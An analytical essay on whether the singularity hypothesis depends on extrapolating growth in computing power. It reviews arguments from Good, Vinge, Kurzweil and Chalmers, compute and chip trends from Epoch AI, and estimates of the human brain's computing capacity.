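# Does the Singularity Hypothesis Rest on Extrapolating from Hardware Growth to Human-Level Intelligence?

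## What the singularity hypothesis says and how it is argued

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving artificial intelligence will quickly become far more intelligent than people, and that this will cause a break in human history. The rapid rise in ability, in which each generation of AI designs a better one, is called an *intelligence explosion*. Since the 1960s, a statistician, a science-fiction writer, an inventor and several philosophers have argued for some form of the hypothesis in different ways. The best-known popular argument is based on computer hardware. Its proponents project the exponential growth of computing power forward and use an estimate of how much computing the human brain does to predict when machines will match human intelligence. They expect an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Other versions of the argument do not appear to rely on hardware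 growth.

*Compute* means computing power, or the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers measure the amount in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and they rate machines in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets researchers get the same result with less compute. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. *Human-level AI* is AI at least as capable as an average human across intellectual tasks, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the most intelligent human. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may be slow or fast.

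### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the hypothesis in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

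Good discussed hardware in the pages around that passage. Good put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about five billion, and they work in parallel to a degree that no computer of the time approached. Computers might come to pulse a million times faster than neurons, but Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", with an artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, Good estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost around a hundred billion dollars. Good also allowed that a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second than the brain performs. These points concern how people might build the first machine. The argument for the explosion doesn't use them, except for a remark that if engineers could build a machine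 of ordinary human attainments, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent, a figure for which Good gave no argument.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the word *singularity* to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who also taught mathematics. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race", but von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word more specifically, for the creation of minds greater than human ones. The essay lists four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement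 of the brain. Vinge thought the first three depend largely on better hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. "Based largely on this trend", Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

This argument extrapolates almost openly from hardware growth, but Vinge expresses many reservations in the same essay. He thought writing the software would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", so the machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He added that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, hardware growth might level off before the machines arrived, and there would never be a singularity.

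The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Vincent Müller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, reconstructs Kurzweil's case from Moore's law, on which computing power has doubled about every two years since 1970 and will go on doubling for some time. From this Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would reach human computing capacity by 2010, that minds would be uploaded to computers by 2030, and that the singularity would occur by 2045. He comes close to defining the singularity as an amount of computing capacity. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the 2005 prediction, he placed it in the decade when each year's new computing capacity would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the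 time of writing. But the 2005 book also calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical", and Kurzweil expected to get that software by reverse-engineering the brain.

### Three ideas with one name

At least three different ideas travel under the word, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The loosest version of the hypothesis is that technological change accelerates until nobody can foresee what comes next. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, collects the quantities that various authors have said are accelerating. Kurzweil uses the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, and Good uses intelligence. Others have used the economy's growth rate, its total output, or the flow of energy through a given mass of matter. Someone could accept that most of these quantities are accelerating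 without believing that any machine will ever redesign itself.

A *speed explosion* is a narrower idea. Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and takes a short version from a 1996 essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work. Human designers take two calendar years for each doubling. If human-level AIs running on the processors they design take over the work, their first doubling also takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time speed would, in theory, be infinite. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

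Good's idea of an *intelligence explosion* concerns growth in the quality of thought. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as conceptually separate, so a machine that is only made faster is no more intelligent, and a speed explosion or an intelligence explosion could in principle happen without the other. Vinge similarly doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce any human insight. The two processes would reinforce each other, though. Chalmers notes that if every two years of machine work yielded a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years, were it not for physical limits.

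Chalmers takes the intelligence explosion as the core meaning of "singularity", and equates the two terms in a later reply to commentators. This matters for the hardware question because a speed explosion involves faster processors by definition, while an intelligence explosion does not.

### The argument from hardware

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, condensed the hardware argument from versions by Solomonoff, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Slightly reworded, it goes like this:

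1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades it will cheaply provide more processing power than the human brain has.
2. Given cheap processing power on that scale, programmers would probably produce the software for human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within about two decades.
3. Therefore human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

The first premise combines a claim about how long a trend will last with an estimate of the brain's computing power. Together they fix the date of *hardware parity*, when a machine matches that estimate. If software takes two decades and the deadline is 2060, parity has to come by about 2040. One doubling every two years from 2010 gives fifteen doublings by then, a factor of about 33,000. Exponential growth also makes the argument fairly robust to errors in the brain estimate. If the estimate is a thousand times too low,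 parity takes ten more doublings, or twenty years, so long as the trend lasts.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) follows the same sequence. It estimates the brain's processing power, then how long hardware would take to match it, and then considers ways to create the software. It makes a case that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

The argument's conclusion is about human-level AI, and superhuman AI appears only as an afterthought to the second premise. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post on the talk that Sandberg and Shulman had just given, extends the reasoning to an intelligence explosion. Moore's law yields cheap human-level processors by, say, 2040; these lead to human-level AI within thirty years; human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion; so there is an explosion by 2070. Sandberg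 found the premise about Moore's law "pretty plausible" and the one about the explosion "moderately plausible", and reported that critics usually attack the step between them, from powerful hardware to working AI. The post gives less attention to the step from human-level AI to an explosion. That step contains no claim about hardware, so it needs support from something other than the record of chips. Sandberg mentions that people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and that evolution did not optimise humans for AI research.

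### The argument without hardware

Chalmers's argument begins with definitions. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. There are then three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI, before long.
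2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Here "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

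None of Chalmers's three premises is about transistors, FLOP or a doubling time, so refuting the hardware argument would not refute them. He defends the equivalence premise by arguing that a brain could be emulated and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. He defends the extension premise by arguing that people could probably improve whatever method produced the first AI, and the amplification premise with Good's reasoning. He also rejects hardware extrapolation as a guide to dates, because he thinks software is the larger bottleneck.

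Without hardware trends, the argument is less precise about timing. The hardware argument narrows the date to a decade, while Chalmers's narrows it only to a span of centuries. Chalmers also still relies on hardware in places. He defends the words "soon after" in the amplification premise by saying that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, and he supports the extension premise by appealing to how computer technology always advances. The claim that superintelligence will come quickly therefore depends on hardware trends in a way that the claim that it will come at all does not.

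Müller's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same broad distinction between two versions of the argument. Kurzweil's concerns computing power, while the version that the entry now describes as more common, with Chalmers as its example, concerns increasing the system's intelligence. An earlier edition put the contrast as intelligence "rather than raw computing power". Müller thinks that equating computing power with intelligence has obvious weaknesses, but he grants Kurzweil that people underestimate exponential growth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts Kurzweil's reliance on hardware with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that conceptual breakthroughs in algorithms are what is missing. Some of the people most worried about an intelligence explosion have agreed with Russell. The Singularity Institute, a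 research organisation that existed to study the prospect, suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". Better algorithms alone could in principle cause an explosion while the stock of hardware stayed fixed, a scenario called a *software intelligence explosion*.

### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

The singularity hypothesis has many versions. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), a critic, defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. In the version discussed here, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows as those agents improve themselves. The discontinuity is a point after which humanity's fate depends largely on machines orders of magnitude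 more intelligent than people. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose view Eden summarises, accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but not the discontinuity, seeing no reason to rank the event above earlier leaps in complexity.

"Accelerating" growth can mean either exponential or hyperbolic growth. Under *exponential growth*, a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period, so its rate of increase is proportional to its size (dx/dt = kx) and its doubling time is constant. Under *hyperbolic growth*, the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the size (dx/dt = kx²), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the curve goes to infinity at a definite date. The speed explosion fits the hyperbolic pattern. If the starting speed is 1, the speed after t years at each doubling is 4/(4 − t), which gives 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a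 half. It passes a thousand a day or two before the end of the fourth year. An exponential curve with the same first doubling takes about twenty years to reach a thousand.

Thorstad observes that most authors have had faster-than-exponential growth in mind. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad also insists that the growth must be *sustained* over several orders of magnitude, which steep growth so far cannot establish. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a well-known 1960 model it would have reached infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

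Moore's law is exponential, so even if it continued indefinitely, it would produce doublings at a constant interval. The shrinking intervals of a hyperbolic explosion would have to come from AI improving its own design. Hardware growth could therefore bear on the singularity hypothesis in two places. It might justify expecting human-level AI, and it might justify expecting an explosion if human-level AI arrives, but establishing one of these claims would not establish the other.

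## How far growth in computing power can be extrapolated

People who cite the trend behind the hardware argument often mean different things by it. Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) preferred to track the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, in constant dollars. He reasoned that this measure also reflects better circuit layout, parallel processing and memory design, which a transistor count misses.

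Kurzweil plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890s US census to the personal computers of the 1990s. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upward. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

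### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil offered his "law of accelerating returns" as an explanation of that curve and a reason to extend it. Any single technology follows an S-curve: growth starts slowly, becomes rapid, then flattens as the method exhausts its potential. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to flatten by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. But price-performance had kept improving through four earlier changes of technology, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. He thought the sixth technology would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

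The growth rate itself rises, in Kurzweil's account, because computers help people design better computers. Let V be computing power per unit cost and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Then dV/dt = cV, which is ordinary exponential growth. Next he adds N, total spending on computation, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V, so dV/dt = cNV. The growth rate of V is cN, and it rises along with spending. The result is a "double exponential", an exponential whose rate of growth is itself growing exponentially. (Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip. Its exponent grows only with the square of time, which is slower. The formula he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

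That fitted formula gives a doubling time of about fourteen months in 2001 and under eleven months in 2025. It also predicts that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for one human brain, around 2023. Kurzweil did not expect the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain this growth until after this century.

### Curves that look exponential before they flatten

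The physicist Theodore Modis thinks that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the logistic curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth achieved so far and to the growth still to come:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before t₀, the curve is practically exponential. When it has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by p/(1 − p). The excess is 11% when the curve is at 10% of its ceiling, 15% at 13% and 100% at 50%. Modis takes a 15% excess as the point where nobody could confuse the two curves. But computers sold in the same year often differ in price-performance by more than 15%, so a chart like Kurzweil's could look exponential for some time after the curve had begun to flatten.

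Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but relies on new technologies to replace old ones. Modis replies that successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves, and the growth of Italy's railways, which came in three. Kurzweil also grants that there is a ceiling. They disagree about how far away it is, and neither can determine that from the early part of a curve.

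Modis tries to estimate how much further computing power can grow. Kurzweil had written that many trends were nearing a "knee" where they begin to transform society, and Modis argues that no process less than about a tenth complete could have such an effect. If so, only a seven- to fourteen-fold increase remains. This estimate rests on three cases (US oil, world population and Moore's law itself) and on a judgment, which Modis calls subjective, about when each began to matter. The method is also unstable. Modis's S-curve for population levels off at 1.75 trillion people when fitted to two thousand years of data, but at less than a hundredth of that when fitted to the years from 1900 to 2009.

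A 1960 model that predicted world population would reach infinity by 2026 is also a good test of extrapolation. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of population from the time of Christ to 1958. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* gives the equation as dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k), with a best-fitting k of about 1, so growth is very nearly hyperbolic. The proposed mechanism was that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its living conditions and grow faster still, which is the same kind of feedback that Kurzweil proposes for computers.

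The formula also worked well for a while. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the predicted "doomsday", population was ahead of the formula's forecast. For 2020 the formula gave about 27 billion people, but there were fewer than 8 billion. The doomsday date, 13 November 2026, has now passed. Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have more children. Shortages of land or food did not cause it, and nothing in the fitted data pointed to the cause. However, the annual growth rate had been falling since the late 1960s, while total population was still on the curve. Because the rate gave this early sign, it is also the figure to watch when extrapolating growth in computing power.

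Chip research gives a further reason for doubt. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the pace of Moore's law with the research effort behind it. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density kept doubling at about the same rate, but the research effort required rose eighteen-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of eighteen, or roughly by half every ten years. This fits badly with Kurzweil's equations, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the resources going in. The comparison is loose, because Kurzweil counts spending on computation rather than research effort, but an eighteen-fold increase in effort only kept the growth rate steady.

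### What happened to chips

In 2001 Kurzweil assumed that smaller transistors would also run faster, so that halving their size would quadruple computing power. This stopped being true in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank, so faster chips would have overheated. Clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz, and designers turned to adding more processors working in parallel.

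Moore's law has slowed, but it did not stop where Kurzweil or Modis thought it would. Modis expected transistor counts to increase at most eight-fold from their 2012 level, with a ceiling by the late 2020s. Poulson, the Intel processor at the end of that data series, had 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip, introduced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, or 104 billion on each. That is a 33-fold increase per piece in twelve years, a doubling about every 2.4 years. The comparison overstates the trend, because the two are different kinds of processor and the Blackwell pieces are larger.

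No sixth technology has replaced the integrated circuit, and AI chips are still made of silicon. Manufacturers now use the third dimension mainly in memory, which they stack in layers and package beside the processor. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series by a research institute that tracks AI development, this memory and the advanced packaging limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

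Price-performance is the quantity Kurzweil plotted, so it gives the fairest test. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the figure grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 of 2016, which also works out to a doubling about every 1.7 years over that longer period.

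Growth has therefore remained exponential, but it has not kept accelerating. Under Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time should by now be under eleven months, but the measured one is longer than the one-year doubling he reported in 2001. Computing power per dollar is also lower than he predicted. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on an average mix of AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second. If one calculation is an eight-bit operation, that is around 1.8 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, or about one-sixtieth of Kurzweil's milestone for 2023 after adjusting for inflation since 2001. At 49% growth a year, chips would reach that milestone in the mid-2030s. Using the best chips on the market, which are two or three times better than the average, would bring the date forward by only two or three years.

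### Compute grew faster than chips improved

The compute used to train the largest models has grown far faster than any of this. The figures below, apart from those for Moore's law, come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | 1.4× | 2 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
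| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | about 7 months |
| Compute used to train a frontier language model, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Suppose a developer trains a model on $100 million worth of chips for 100 days, and wants next year's run to use five times as much compute. A year later, $100 million buys chips with 1.49 times the performance. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the new run lasts 140 days. Cheaper chips and a longer run together give 1.49 × 1.4 ≈ 2.1 times the compute. To reach five times, the developer has to spend 2.4 times as much on chips, or $240 million.

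On a logarithmic scale, where the shares add up, cheaper chips account for about 25% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 21% and larger chip purchases for 54%. But longer runs also cost money, because chips in use for 140 days are unavailable for other work. If the developer pays for chips by the day, the bill rises by a factor of 2.4 × 1.4 ≈ 3.4, close to Epoch's separate estimate of 3.5. Counted this way, growth in spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute.

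In another breakdown, covering large models since 2018, Epoch AI finds that the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. Faster chips seem to account for a similar share of the growth here, about 27%, but they also cost more. The GB300 is roughly 200 times as powerful as the P100 at about 5.5 times the price. Over the longer period since 2010, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI attributes most of the increase to spending.

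Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of about 10,000. Chips improving at 49% a year would account for a factor of about ten. The remaining factor of about 1,000 came from larger budgets and longer training runs.

Kurzweil's curve shows how much computing a dollar buys. His model includes spending only as something that makes this figure improve faster, so the curve leaves out the extra compute developers get from larger budgets and longer running times. Extending it from 2020 would have badly underestimated how much compute AI developers would soon be using, even with Kurzweil's faster doubling times. This extra compute is an awkward defence of the hardware argument, because Shulman and Sandberg's first premise is that hardware will *cheaply* provide more processing power than the brain has, and a thousand-fold increase in budgets and running time does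 not make computing cheaper. It does allow a few rich companies to reach a given amount of compute many years before improvements in price-performance alone would have taken them there.

The most recent part of the training trend is the least certain, because leading companies now disclose little about their models. The largest known training run is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At five-fold annual growth, the record should have passed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Nobody outside the companies has identified a run that large. Growth may have slowed, or the companies may just be keeping the figure secret.

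### Time, power, chips and money

Growth from longer training runs will be the first source of growth to end. A developer is largely committed to the chips and methods available when training starts, while better ones keep arriving. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, and the model has to be ready by a fixed date, a run of T years yields effective compute proportional to T × g^(−T), which is greatest when T = 1/ln g. If methods improve three-fold a year and price-performance improves 1.35-fold (the slightly lower estimate in Epoch's analysis of run lengths), g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, five-fold annual growth becomes 3.6-fold, unless developers buy still more chips to compensate.

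Electricity has so far been less of an obstacle. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, the 2022 chip usually used as the unit of comparison. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's 2026 dashboard, *AI Data Centers*. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this pace cannot last, because bigger projects take longer to build. It gave Meta's Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, a lead time of four to five years, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. Lead times do slow growth, but less than that estimate suggested. The dashboard projects that Hyperion will have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and puts the construction time of a gigawatt site at about two years.

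The supply of chips limits growth in computing power in both the near and the long term. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that chip manufacturing will yield more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ operations in a year at full speed. If the stock tripled every year until 2034, the cumulative total would be about 2 × 10³⁴, a fiftieth of that limit. Growth has already slowed, though. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold chips rose about six-fold in 2023 and has risen 2.5-fold a year since.

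Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that compute, investment and energy use can all continue on their current trends until 2030. According to the report, the most likely causes of an earlier departure from these trends are a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up growth.

Money is the hardest limit to get around. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and spending 1.7 times as much on chips that are 1.49 times as cost-effective gives almost exactly the 2.5-fold growth in new capacity. The leading AI developers have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs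 don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI together at 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will be using about 80% of it within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the total.

For total computing power to keep growing four-fold a year, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, even allowing for better chips. That spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, and seven more doublings would take it past 100%. If spending levels off, the industry can still add chips every year, but growth in the computing power it buys each year will slow towards the rate at which chips improve, currently a doubling every 1.7 years.

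Epoch sees one way around this: AI could speed up economic growth enough for the economy to afford the chips. AI well short of human level might produce some of that extra growth. But anyone who predicts human-level AI on the premise of decades of fast compute growth cannot also rely on human-level AI to pay for that growth.

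## How much computing power a human brain represents

The date of hardware parity depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one uses. Kurzweil's is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, but published estimates range from 10¹² to 10⁴³, largely because people have answered different questions. No instrument can settle the matter because, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, brains don't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. Every estimate therefore has to translate what a brain does into computer operations.

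### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and engineers had written robot-vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
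2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina seems to process ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at about one-thirtieth efficiency on a problem as unnatural as chess. But there is no independent evidence for that fraction. If his estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

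Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second amounts to a thousand per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate assumes efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) examined both Moravec's estimate for the retina and the factor used to scale it up to the whole brain. The retina does things that Moravec's programs did not. It anticipates motion, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapts to the light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. The scaling factor depends on what is counted. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses,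 the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Depending on the factor, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

Newer models of the retina give higher estimates. Two research groups trained artificial neural networks to predict the firing of real retinal cells, and Carlsmith estimates that running such networks for a whole retina would take 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these results little weight because the networks may be far bigger than the task requires. Image classifiers, for example, use a similar amount of compute to process much larger images.

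### Regions and synapses

Kurzweil applied the same approach to other parts of the brain. In the 2005 book, he used a simulation of the regions that locate sounds to estimate that the whole brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. He based another estimate on a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps control movement. That simulation used 10⁸ calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron, so the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

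The two results differ only by a factor of ten, but both assume that the simulation captured everything the region does and that the region is typical of the brain. The cerebellum is a doubtful sample because it contains about 80% of the brain's neurons in about 10% of its mass, and most of those neurons have comparatively few synapses.

The commonest method, and the source of Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶, is to count signals. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse to its synapses, where the pulse nudges other neurons towards firing or away from it. The estimate is a product:

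operations per second = number of synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Each of these quantities is uncertain. The table works the product with several sets of inputs, all of which Carlsmith reports or uses.

| Inputs | Synapses | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
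| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 (bits) | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Every synapse updated each millisecond | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 1 | 10¹⁸ |

The evidence is best for the firing rate, and it counts against the older estimates. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the energy that firing requires to calculate an average rate of 0.16 pulses per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He found that a sustained rate of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Kurzweil's 200 and Bostrom's 100 are therefore probably at least a hundred times too high. Replacing Kurzweil's 200 signals per second with one lowers his estimate to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's.

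Researchers agree much less on the number of operations per signal. If a signal only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, one addition captures it. A hundred operations would cover the way the effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and probably the changes in synapses that underlie learning. The last row of the table also counts the computation needed to simulate idle synapses, which alone can add three orders of magnitude or more.

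### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. The *mechanistic* method adds up the compute needed to model the brain's signalling. This includes modelling the synapses and whether each neuron fires. Common models of firing need between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s across 10¹¹ neurons, which is the same range as for the synapses. Carlsmith judged that learning fits within this range too, and that slower or less precise signals, such as those carried by diffusing chemicals, add little.

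The *functional* method, which Moravec used, scales up from the computing power machines need to do the job of one part of the brain. The *limit* method uses physics to set an upper bound. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. For the *communication* method, AI Impacts estimated how much traffic the brain's connections carry and multiplied it by the usual ratio of calculation to traffic in computers, to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet that estimate and relied mostly on the mechanistic range.

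In the review, Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, presents these as personal judgments in a field without a consensus.

Two examples in the review show how inaccurate such a count could be. One research team trained a network to reproduce a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and running it takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If every neuron needed that much, the brain would need 10²¹ FLOP/s. The other example is Nvidia's V100 chip. Someone who did not understand the chip might multiply its 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors by a billion clock ticks a second and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, when it performs about 10¹⁴. Counting parts overstates the chip's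 power 200,000-fold, and counting synapses may also overstate the brain's. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect lower numbers stronger than those to expect higher ones, but admits that it is easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

Later papers have mostly borrowed this result. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses 10¹⁵ unchanged. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from 10¹⁵ and raises it about thirtyfold on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, with an uncertainty of a factor of a hundred in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says that the underlying question "has no canonical answer".

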